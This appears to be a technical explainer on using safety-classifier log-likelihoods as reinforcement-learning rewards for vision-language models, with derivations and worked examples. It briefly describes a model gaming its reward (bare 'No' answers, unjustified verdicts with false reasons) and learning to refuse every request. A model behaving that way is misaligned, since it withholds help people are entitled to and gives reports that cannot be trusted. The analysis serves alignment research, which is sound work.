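# Classifier Log-Likelihoods as Reward Signals for Vision-Language Model Safety

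## Vision-language models, safety classifiers and training by reward

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Chatbots that accept photographs are the familiar example. Developers can make a VLM safer with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward can come from human raters, fixed rules or another model, including a safety classifier, which assigns probabilities to labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". The log-likelihood reward is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the label the developers want. Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, used this kind of reward to train a VLM to recognise harmful images.

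### From image to answer

Most current VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a large language model. The encoder divides the image into small square patches and turns them into vectors (lists of numbers) that describe their content. The language model represents each token of text, which is a word or piece of a word, as a vector too. The connecting network converts the patch vectors into the format that the language model uses for text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the Qwen 2.5 VL models, the converted patch vectors sit in the language model's context next to the vectors of the question.

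*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a very simple version of this design. Qu and colleagues later trained a model from the same family. LLaVA's connecting network is a single matrix W, which turns the encoder's output g(image) into the visual tokens W · g(image). Newer designs are more complex. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer network that compresses each 2×2 block of visual features into one token, plus extra connections that carry features from the middle of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model.

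The language model then writes the answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

p(answer | image, question) = p(token 1 | image, question) × p(token 2 | image, question, token 1) × …

A VLM has a probability distribution over possible answers to a question. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy. Training by reward changes these probabilities.

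### Why safety learned on text may not carry over to images

The language model inside a VLM has usually had safety training, so it refuses many harmful requests in text. Whether these refusals extend to images depends largely on how closely the connecting network's representation of an image matches the language model's representation of a description of that image.

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether safety on text carries over to images. They collected 20,531 harmful images, generated a caption for each, and gave three VLMs either the image or the caption with an instruction to describe the harmful content. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B avoided a harmful response for 52% of the captions about guns and 2% of the gun images. Qwen-VL-Chat did so for 89% of the captions about knives and 5% of the knife images. The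 underlying language models scored about the same on captions as the VLMs did, so adding vision preserved safety on text but did not extend it to images.

Their explanation is that refusals begin in particular layers of the language model, where the internal vectors for an image differ too much from those for a text with the same meaning. The data that teach a language model to handle images also contain few harmful examples. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) found a correlation that fits their explanation. When an attack with a harmful image succeeded, the image's tokens lay further from the vectors of unsafe words than when the model resisted.

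Xu and colleagues tested models that are now old, and the gap has narrowed in some newer ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, gave ten VLMs a neutral request to list the steps of the activity in an image. Qwen3-VL-8B refused for 89% of harmful pictures and 95% of harmful texts rendered as images. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused for 10% and 62%, respectively. Li and colleagues also located about 88 neurons per model, under 0.01% of the total, whose removal substantially reduced refusals of harmful text. They found no comparably small set for images. Refusal in these models still seems to depend mainly on text. Qu and colleagues measured a related gap when they asked VLMs to judge whether content was safe.

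Some requests are harder still to classify because their safety depends on the image and text together. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, give the example of a question about how to serve a dish, which is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food and harmful if the food is spoiled. A request to describe the spoiled dish is harmless. A safety classifier that uses only the image will flag the request to describe the spoiled dish, and one that uses only the text will miss the harmful question about serving it. Even a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a classifier combines the two inputs. On one set of paired prompts, a simple classifier given a blank grey image instead of the photograph still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about 96% of the time.

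### Two kinds of safety classifier

The older kind of classifier is a text encoder with a classification head, a small layer on top that computes one raw score per label. A common encoder is RoBERTa, a small language model that turns a passage into vectors and does not write text. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to sort VLM answers into "safe", "unsafe" and "N/A", the last for answers that take no position. This classifier estimates the verdict an answer expresses from the text alone, without the image, and the developers compare that verdict with a label that people have already given to the image.

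Raw scores can be any numbers, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose there are two labels, and the raw scores are 2 for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe". Then e² is 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, and the probability of "safe" is

q = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1) ≈ 0.88

The logit of a probability is its log-odds, log(q / (1 − q)). Here it is log(0.88 / 0.12), or 2, which is exactly the difference between the two raw scores. A probability cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, but a logit has no upper or lower limit. (Much of the machine-learning literature also uses the word "logits" for the raw scores themselves.)

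Cross-entropy measures how badly the classifier's probabilities fit the correct label. With one correct label, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave that label. If "safe" is correct, the cross-entropy in the example is −log 0.88, or about 0.13. If "unsafe" is correct, it is −log 0.12, or about 2.12. Training reduces this loss on labelled examples, and a confident mistake adds much more to the loss than a hesitant one.

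The newer kind of classifier is a guard model, which developers build from a language model or a VLM. It receives the content together with instructions, and it writes its verdict as text. It has no separate head, but its next-token scores contain the same information. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe the usual method of getting it out: take the raw scores of the label tokens, ignore the rest of the vocabulary, and apply softmax to what remains. For a guard that writes "safe" or "unsafe", this gives

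q(safe) = exp(z_safe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

where z is the raw score of each token. The two values now add up to 1, even if the guard had put some probability on other words. They are not automatically trustworthy as probabilities, and the same study found that guards tend towards overconfidence.

The division between the two kinds is not strict. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a text-only guard in both forms. One writes its label as text, and the other uses a classification head to check an answer token by token as it is generated.

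Many guards that accept images have appeared since 2025. Text-only guards cannot replace them, since every one that *GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested had an F1 score of zero on image inputs. F1 combines the share of harmful items that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Llama Guard 3 Vision accepts images, but it scored only 0.5 out of 100 on images alone and 55 on image-text pairs. The paper's own guard, the 7-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner-VL, scored 71 and 86.

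Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and accepts mixed text and images, and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) introduced a guard that also covers video and audio. Three more image-text guards appeared in the summer of 2026, and they show how differently a guard can deliver its verdict:

- *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter guard that answers one yes-or-no question about the content, such as whether it promotes violence. Softmax over the "yes" and "no" tokens gives a continuous score, and the guard flags content above 0.5. The meaning of "yes" depends on the question, since about 30% of the image questions in its training ask the reverse (whether the image is safe). Anyone who wants a reward from this guard has to check which token is the desirable one.
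- *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, describes a guard that takes the safety rules as part of its input. In its hybrid mode it first produces "safe" or "unsafe" and renormalises the two probabilities. If the result passes a threshold it stops there, and otherwise it goes through the rules one by one before a final answer.
- Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, present a 4-billion-parameter guard from NVIDIA that classifies the prompt, the image and the answer together. It averaged an F1 of 0.81 on unsafe image-text prompts, against 0.68 for the best competitor in their comparison. It also wrongly flagged 3% of harmless images, mostly documents. It can give a label directly or reason first, and reasoning did not consistently improve its accuracy.

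A guard that outputs its label directly is more convenient for a reward, because one pass gives the label's probability. When a guard reasons first, the probability of the final label depends on the sampled reasoning, so the same answer can receive different scores on different runs.

### Training by reward, step by step

Suppose the prompt x is a violent photograph with the question "Is this image safe for viewing on social media?" The program samples several answers y from the policy, and a scoring procedure gives each answer a reward r(x, y). The program then adjusts the policy's parameters to make higher-reward answers more probable and lower-reward answers less probable, and repeats the cycle with new prompts. Nobody has to write example answers, but the policy must produce a good answer at least occasionally, because the method can only reinforce answers it samples.

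"Better" here means better than expected. The program subtracts a baseline from each reward to get the advantage A. Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Qu and colleagues used, normally gets its baseline from a second network that learns to predict the reward. It also limits the size of each update. Let K be the probability of an answer under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. PPO maximises the average of

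min(K · A, clip(K, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" holds K between the two limits and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Take a good answer that had a probability of 10%. Once the update has raised it to 12%, K has reached 1.2, and pushing further earns nothing more from this batch. The limit is there because the samples came from the old policy and become a poor guide as the new policy moves away from it. In practice, programs usually compute K for each token and not for the whole answer.

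Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the second network. It samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the policy gives four answers about the violent photograph, three of which correctly identify it as unsafe, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 0.58 and the wrong one gets about −1.73. If all four answers had earned the same reward, every difference from the mean would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group. *SingGuard* adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero in that case. GRPO avoids the memory and training that a value-predicting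 network requires, but it needs several samples for every prompt.

### Keeping the policy close to where it started

A policy that only chases reward can lose other abilities along the way. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x))

Here π is the policy, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward when the prompts come from the training set and the answers come from the policy. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. For example, an answer that the policy gives twice as often as the reference model has a log ratio of log 2, about 0.69. β sets how strongly the objective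 penalizes this divergence. Only the reward counts when β is zero, while a very large β keeps the policy almost unchanged.

PPO's clipping limits how far each update moves the model from the most recent policy, but many small updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty discourages this by penalizing the total distance from the starting policy. Some developers omit the penalty. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained their guard model, GuardReasoner-VL, with GRPO and no KL term, to constrain it less. That seems easier to justify for a guard, which performs one task, than for a general VLM, which must still read charts and answer ordinary questions after safety training.

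The reward r is usually a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the developers' real goal, but the objective treats it as the goal itself. Qu and colleagues point out that a VLM could maximise a reward for correct verdicts by answering just "No" about every unsafe image, which is correct but tells the user very little.

### Why reuse a classifier as the reward

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on good answers that people have written. Next, they show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and train a reward model to score the preferred answer higher. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, using the reward model to supply r.

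Qu and colleagues skipped the first two stages. Writing good answers by hand is slow, and different annotators bring different biases. Taking answers from a stronger model did not work well either, because GPT-4V often refused to discuss the harmful images instead of explaining what was wrong with them. But to evaluate existing VLMs, they had already built a classifier that could recognise whether an answer called an image safe or unsafe, and they had the correct label for every training image. Comparing the classifier's output with the image's label gave them a reward for any answer the policy might produce, without preference data or a new reward model. People still had to label the images and a few hundred sample answers for the classifier, but they did not have to write or rank answers for the policy to learn from.

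## What the log-likelihood reward is, and how it differs from similar scores

For a prompt x, which here includes both the image and the question, and an answer y, the log-likelihood reward is

r(x, y) = log q(c* | x, y)

where c* is the desired label and q is the classifier's probability for it. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a reward of about −0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives −2.30. The reward approaches zero as the classifier becomes certain of c*, and it has no lower limit.

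A reward that never rises above zero can still reinforce good answers, because training uses the advantage rather than the reward itself. Suppose the policy samples these two answers and the baseline is their mean reward, −1.20. The better answer then has an advantage of +1.10 and the worse one has −1.10, before any rescaling.

### Why this is minus the cross-entropy loss

Cross-entropy compares the correct distribution over labels, P, with the classifier's distribution, q:

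H(P, q) = −Σ P(c) log q(c | x, y)

The sum runs over all the labels. If exactly one label is correct, P is 1 for c* and 0 for the others, so only one term survives:

H(P, q) = −log q(c* | x, y) = −r(x, y)

The reward uses the same formula as classifier training, but to train the policy instead of the classifier. Developers train the classifier by adjusting its parameters to reduce the loss on fixed text. When they train the policy, they keep the classifier fixed, and the policy learns to write text on which the loss is low. Qu and colleagues write their reward as Σ P log q + γ · ℓ(y), where P comes from the image's label, ℓ(y) is the normalised length of the answer, and γ is a weight.

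The identity requires a single correct label. Suppose developers set P to two thirds "unsafe" and one third "safe" because their annotators disagreed. The sum is then highest when the classifier's output has the same split, so the policy would get the most reward for an answer that sounds two-thirds sure.

Developers also have to decide which labels q covers. The guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context. Suppose it assigns an answer probabilities of 0.20 for "safe", 0.75 for "controversial" and 0.05 for "unsafe". With all three labels, the reward for "safe" is log 0.20, or −1.61. If the developers drop "controversial" and renormalise, the probability of "safe" becomes 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80 and the reward rises to −0.22.

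Some rewards of this form do not renormalise. *TOPReward* (2026), a robotics paper, shows a VLM a video of a robot, asks whether the robot completed its task, and uses the log-probability of the token "True" as the reward. Any probability the VLM puts on another token, even "Yes", lowers this score.

### Fixed-target and label-matched designs

Developers can choose c* in two ways, and the choice changes what the model is trained to do. In the fixed-target design, c* is always "safe", and the classifier judges whether the answer is harmful. In the label-matched design, c* is the image's known label, and the classifier checks whether the answer states it.

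- Fixed-target: r(x, y) = log q(answer is safe | x, y)
- Label-matched: r(x, y) = log q(answer gives the image's label | y)

Qu and colleagues used the label-matched design. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, uses a fixed-target reward. It renormalises a guard model's probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe" and uses the probability of "safe" as the reward. The logarithm of that probability would be the log-likelihood reward.

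The two designs are easy to confuse because their classifiers can use the same labels with different meanings. Suppose a VLM warns that a photograph shows a hate symbol and should not go on social media. A guard model should label this answer "safe" because it is harmless, while Qu and colleagues' RoBERTa classifier should label it "unsafe" because it calls the image unsafe. A developer who used the RoBERTa classifier with c* set to "safe" for every prompt would train the VLM to call every image safe.

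A label-matched reward needs a safety label for every training image, but its classifier only has the easy task of recognising which verdict an answer expresses. Qu and colleagues annotated 480 answers and trained a classifier on some of them, and it was 99% accurate on the rest. A fixed-target reward needs no image labels, but its classifier has to judge harm. The Qwen team used over 1.19 million examples to train Qwen3Guard, although it also covers many kinds of harm and 119 languages.

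The label-matched design can teach a VLM to recognise unsafe images, but it works only for questions with a known verdict, so it cannot teach the model how to respond when someone asks for help with a crime. The fixed-target design covers such open requests, but it teaches the model to judge images correctly only where a wrong judgement makes the answer itself harmful.

Fixed-target training also needs prompts that the policy sometimes answers harmfully and sometimes harmlessly. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained the VLM Qwen3-VL-2B with a classifier's probabilities as the reward. Of 598 candidate harmful prompts, only 130 produced both harmful and harmless answers in four attempts. The others would have given GRPO little to compare.

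Han's reward also uses a label, but to select the desired behaviour, whereas in Qu and colleagues' design the label is the content that the answer must state. Each of Han's training prompts comes from a set of either harmful or benign requests, and that label determines which question the scorer answers. For a harmful request, the reward is 1 − p(harm), where p(harm) is the probability that the model's answer gives real help with the request. For a benign request, it is 0.65 × p(useful) + 0.35 × (1 − p(refusal)).

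*SafeGuard-VL*, a method from *Towards Policy Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), is closer to the label-matched design. It trains a VLM to flag unsafe images with rewards tied to a given set of safety rules. In the paper's test set, annotators labelled images under five sets of rules. With such a reward, c* depends on the rules as well as the image, so the same photograph can have different correct labels under different rules.

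### Log-likelihood, probability, logit and hard label

This table compares four ways to turn the same classifier output into a reward, at five values of q, the probability of the desired label. The hard-label reward here is 1 if q is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

| q | Log-likelihood, log q | Probability, q | Logit, log(q / (1 − q)) | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.01 | −4.60 | 0 |
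| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 0.99 | −0.010 | 0.99 | 4.60 | 1 |
| 0.999 | −0.001 | 0.999 | 6.91 | 1 |
| Range | no lower limit, at most 0 | 0 to 1 | no limits | 0 or 1 |

The log-likelihood rises much faster when q is low than when q is high. Its slope is 1/q, which is 100 at q = 0.01 and about 1 at q = 0.99. Raising q from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009.

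The probability has a slope of 1 everywhere, so the same two improvements add 0.01 and 0.009. The logit is steep at both ends, so the improvements add 0.70 and 2.31. The log-likelihood is almost the same as the logit for very bad answers, and for very good ones it changes at almost the same rate as the probability. The hard label is flat everywhere except for a jump at the threshold.

The first three rewards rank any two answers in the same order, but they can still rank policies differently, because training maximises the average reward. Suppose one policy always gives answers with q = 0.5, and a second gives answers with q = 0.99 half the time and q = 0.01 the other half. Their average probabilities are equal, and so are their average logits. Their average log-likelihoods are −0.69 and −2.31, so the log-likelihood reward is much higher for the first policy, which never gives an answer with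 a very low q. The average hard label is higher for the second policy, which passes the threshold half the time.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, recommend the reward log σ(logit) for a classifier that outputs a logit and is trained with cross-entropy on single answers marked good or bad. The function σ turns the logit into a probability, so this reward is the log-likelihood of "good". They base their argument for it on the policy that the KL-penalised objective converges to.

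With more than two labels, the logit is no longer the difference between two raw scores. If the classifier gives 0.6 to "unsafe", 0.1 to "safe" and 0.3 to "N/A", the logit of "unsafe" is log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. The raw score for "unsafe" minus the raw score for "safe" is log(0.6 / 0.1), or 1.79.

The raw score for a single label differs from the log-likelihood because it can rise without any change in the probability the classifier gives that label. Raw scores of 2 for the desired label and 0 for the other give the desired label a probability of 0.88, and so do scores of 5 and 3, but the reward rises from 2 to 5. Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, an older tutorial on text-only models, used a RoBERTa toxicity classifier with the labels "neutral" and "toxic". It compared three rewards: the probability of "neutral", the logarithm of the toxicity score and the raw score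 for "neutral". Training converged most smoothly with the raw score.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability with the hard label more cleanly. They trained the text-only model Llama-3.1-8B with rewards from Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes". The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and GRPO learned nothing from a prompt when all eight received the same reward. This happened for 92% of the harmful prompts with the hard label and 70–75% with the probability.

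Training with the probability also gave better results than training with the hard label on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The original model complied with 28.7% of the requests. The two runs trained with the probability complied with 4.0% and 15.3%, and the two trained with the hard label complied with 16.3% and 16.7%. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only two runs of each kind and the probability runs differed widely. The experiment did not include the log-likelihood.

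### The policy's own log-likelihood, and steering without training

Several recent papers on reasoning use "log-probability reward" for a score that involves no classifier. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, have the policy write out its reasoning z for a question p. They then measure how probable the same policy finds a known reference answer a*:

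R = log π(a* | p, z)

This method rewards reasoning that makes the reference answer, a*, more likely. The model being trained is also the scorer, so an update can raise the reward by improving the reasoning or by directly making a* more probable. A frozen safety classifier shares no parameters with the policy, so the policy can raise the reward only by writing different answers. The reference-answer method also requires a reference answer for every question, which Qu and colleagues' classifier does not need.

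Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the log-probability was the only reward they tested that worked well on both short and long answers. The plain probability failed on long answers because it was practically zero. A long answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so 200 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. A classifier gives a probability for one label, which is rarely anywhere near that small, so the finding is weaker evidence for taking the logarithm of a classifier's output than for taking the logarithm of a long answer's probability.

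*RLPR* (2025) averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens instead of using their tiny product, which was too sensitive to small changes such as synonyms. These probabilities also come from the policy itself, not from a classifier.

Developers can also use a learned safety score to steer a model's output without training the model on it. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) describes a system that blends a language model's raw token scores with a learned estimate of how safe each continuation is. The scores from the paper's Llama model average 20 to 30, while the safety values are usually around 0.5 to 1, so the system uses a coefficient to bring them to a similar scale. This kind of steering needs a safety score for unfinished answers, and the scorer has to run whenever the model is in use. A classifier used as a reward scores finished answers during training, and developers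 can remove it afterwards.

### Refusals, non-answers and false reasons

A refusal such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" is harmless text, so a fixed-target reward gives it close to the maximum on every prompt. The Qwen team's simplest reward is 1 if Qwen3Guard labels both the reasoning and the answer "safe", and 0 otherwise. They warn that a model may learn to refuse everything under such a reward. To prevent this, *Self-ReSET* (2026), a method for text-only reasoning models, gives a refusal 1 if the prompt is known to be harmful and 0 if it is known to be benign. Lee and colleagues instead ask Jev separately whether the answer declines the request, and use the result for prompts that are not harmful.

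In a label-matched design, the reward for a refusal depends on how the annotators labelled refusals when building the classifier. Qu and colleagues counted them as "unsafe", on the grounds that the image had triggered the model's safeguards. A refusal therefore earns a high reward for an unsafe image and a low one for a safe image. Qu and colleagues also released a classifier for multiple-choice questions about image content, which counts the same refusal as "N/A".

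An answer that takes no position, such as "It is hard to tell", is also harmless and would normally do well under a fixed-target reward, but it does badly under the label-matched reward. Suppose the classifier gives 0.96 to "N/A" and 0.02 each to "safe" and "unsafe". The reward is then log 0.02, or −3.91, whatever the image's label. A wrong verdict that leaves the correct label with a probability of 0.01 gets −4.61, so avoiding the question scores only slightly better than getting it wrong. Qu and colleagues left out "N/A" answers when they measured accuracy, so their accuracy score does not penalise them.

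Neither design checks whether the reasons in an answer are true. If a VLM calls a photograph of a swastika unsafe "because it shows a burning car", the reward is still high because the verdict matches the label. Qu and colleagues' length bonus would reward a longer explanation whether or not it was correct. Their human raters scored informativeness, which included recognising the specific concept in the image, but those ratings were used in the evaluation, not the reward.

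*SafeCap* (2026) adds a partial check. The VLM writes a caption as well as an answer, and a frozen text-only model answers the question using the caption in place of the image. The caption earns a reward only if the two answers agree about whether the situation is risky. This discourages captions that omit the evidence for the verdict. The check cannot reliably catch made-up details, because a caption describing a danger that isn't in the image could lead the text-only model to the same verdict as the VLM.

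### What the classifier receives

A label-matched classifier does not need the image, but it may need the question. Qu and colleagues phrased all five of their questions so that "No" means the image is unsafe. If the question were "Is this image harmful?", "No" would mean the image is safe, and a classifier that received only the answer could not distinguish the two cases.

For a fixed-target classifier, leaving out the image is a bigger restriction. Han's scorer reads the request and the answer but not the image, on the argument that harmful help appears in the text of the answer even when the request was in the image. Han compared two judges with a human annotator who could see the images. The text-only judge agreed with the annotator more closely, with a kappa of 0.85 against 0.71 for a judge that read the image. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.)

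That result supports text-only scoring for the kind of prompt Han tested, such as a picture that spells out a request for dangerous instructions. An answer that complies with such a prompt usually reads as harmful by itself. The result does not settle cases like the question about serving the spoiled dish. A text-only classifier would give the answer "Serve it cold with lemon" the same q whether the food is fresh or spoiled, so the reward could not teach the VLM to check the food.

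A guard that accepts images can in principle make this distinction, but developers still have to choose which of its outputs to use as the reward. *ProGuard* (2025) describes a guard that handles text, images or both and labels the user's request and the model's response separately. Only the response label is useful as a reward, because the request label is the same for every answer to a given prompt and would make every advantage zero under GRPO.

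## What a model trained on this reward converges to

The KL-penalised objective has a closed-form optimal policy for any reward and any β above zero. With the log-likelihood reward and β = 1, that policy is the reference model conditioned on the classifier's desired label. It gives the same answers as the reference model, but the lower the probability the classifier assigns to the desired label for an answer, the rarer that answer becomes.

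### Deriving the optimum

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation for now. Written as a sum over answers, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) are not probabilities, because they do not add up to 1. Call their total Z, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

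π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at π = π*, so π* is the unique best policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) contains the same proof. The last line also shows that maximising this objective is the same as moving the policy towards a fixed target distribution.

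With the log-likelihood reward, exp(r/β) is exp(log q / β), which is q^(1/β). Putting the prompt back in,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · q(c* | x, y)^(1/β) / Z(x)

### Conditioning on the classifier's label

At β = 1 the exponent disappears, and the formula is Bayes' rule:

p(y | x, c*) = π_ref(y | x) · q(c* | x, y) / p(c* | x)

The reference model supplies the prior probability of each answer, and the classifier supplies the probability of the label c* given that answer. Z(x) is the probability that an answer sampled from the reference model gets that label. Developers could produce the same distribution without training, by sampling answers from the reference model and keeping each one with probability q. Training lets the model sample from this distribution directly, without generating and discarding answers.

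*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) sets out this interpretation. Its appendix uses the log probability that a text is non-offensive as its example reward, which is a fixed-target log-likelihood reward. The paper also separates two ways training can fail. The developers may choose a target distribution that does not capture what they want, or the algorithm may not get close enough to the target. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) extends conditioning beyond reinforcement learning. Training a model from the start to imitate internet text conditioned on a preference score worked better than the other pretraining methods Korbak tried.

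Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the target, the reference model conditioned on the answer being "good", to the reward that produces it. For the general formula to give π_ref · p(good)^(1/β), the reward must be log p(good), up to a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. This is the main theoretical reason to prefer the log-likelihood to other functions of q.

At β = 0.1, the optimum contains q¹⁰, the probability that ten independent draws of the label would all be c*. The classifier has judged the answer only once, so using a small β amounts to counting the same evidence many times.

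### A worked example

Suppose the image is unsafe, the question is whether it is safe for social media, and the reference model has three possible answers. It gives "Yes, it is fine" with probability 0.6, a bare "No." with probability 0.1, and "No, because..." with probability 0.3. The classifier assigns probabilities of 0.02, 0.98 and 0.95, respectively, that these answers express the correct verdict.

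| Policy | "Yes, it is fine" | "No." | "No, because..." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | <0.001 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Optimum at β = 0.01 | <0.001 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| No KL penalty | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At β = 1 the weights are 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012, 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098 and 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. Dividing each by their sum, 0.395, gives the second row. The explained answer is more likely than the bare "No." because the reference model gave it three times as often, and the classifier scores "No." only slightly higher, which is too little to offset that difference.

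As β falls, that slight preference counts for more. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the log-ratio of any two answers at the optimum:

log( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

Here the two refusals to approve the image differ by only 0.031 in reward and by log 3, or 1.10, in log-probability under the reference model. They become equally likely at β = 0.031 / 1.10 ≈ 0.028, and below that value most of the model's refusals give no explanation.

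Without a KL penalty, the model converges to putting all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, which is "No." Qu and colleagues worried about this outcome, and their length bonus works against it. In this example, the explained answer would win if its bonus were just over 0.031 larger than the bonus for "No." Korbak and colleagues call the general problem distribution collapse. They stress that it would occur even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, because a reward-only objective penalises any probability on the second-best answer.

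At β = 1, the penalty prevents this. A policy that always answers "No." gets a reward of −0.02 minus a penalty of log(1 / 0.1), or 2.30, for a total of −2.32. That is hardly better than the unchanged reference model's −2.36, and well below the optimum of −0.93.

Like GuardReasoner-VL, the main *SafeCap* models were trained without a KL penalty, so the conditioning result does not describe their target. According to *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), developers commonly set β = 0 for tasks with checkable answers and more often keep the penalty for tasks without checkable answers, where reward hacking is a bigger concern. Training against a learned safety classifier seems closer to the second kind of task, even when the classifier's labels are accurate.

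### The optimum under other rewards

The same formula gives the target for the other rewards that developers can compute from q:

| Reward | β | "Yes, it is fine" | "No." | "No, because..." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, q | 1 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Probability, q | 0.1 | <0.001 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Logit | 1 | 0.001 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Logit | 0.1 | <0.001 | >0.999 | <0.001 |
| Hard label | 1 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
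| Hard label | 0.1 | <0.001 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The probability reward, which *ThinkSafe* uses, lies between 0 and 1. The formula therefore multiplies the worst possible answer by exp(0) = 1 and the best by exp(1/β), so no answer's multiplier is less than exp(−1/β) times another's. At β = 1 this ratio is 37%, so the wrong answer in the example remains common however certain the classifier is. The log-likelihood reward has no such lower limit, because its multiplier, q^(1/β), goes to zero as q does.

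The floor depends heavily on β. In this example, it is about 0.005% at β = 0.1, where the probability and the log-likelihood have almost the same optimum. With the small values of β that developers often use, the choice between these two rewards changes the target much less than one might expect from the Bayes' rule argument. The choice can still change how training proceeds, because the two rewards give bad answers very different advantages.

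A hard-label reward also leaves a minimum probability of unsafe answers, which developers can lower by increasing the penalty. *BSO* (2026) subtracts a fixed amount C from the reward of every unsafe answer, which multiplies that answer's weight by exp(−C/β). As C goes to infinity, the probability of an unsafe answer at the optimum goes to zero. A log-likelihood reward sets the penalty from the classifier's confidence, but because softmax never outputs exactly zero, the optimum keeps some probability on every answer the reference model could give. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that near such an optimum, making bad outputs even rarer lowers the score on the objective.

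The logit has the opposite problem, at the top of the scale. Wang and colleagues compare two answers, one with q = 0.99 and one with q = 0.999. At β = 1, a logit reward multiplies the reference model's probability ratio of the better answer to the other by 10, while a log-likelihood reward multiplies it by 1.01. At β = 0.1, the factors are about ten billion and 1.09. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned model can reliably tell two such answers apart. If it can't, the logit reward causes an enormous shift in behaviour based on what may be noise.

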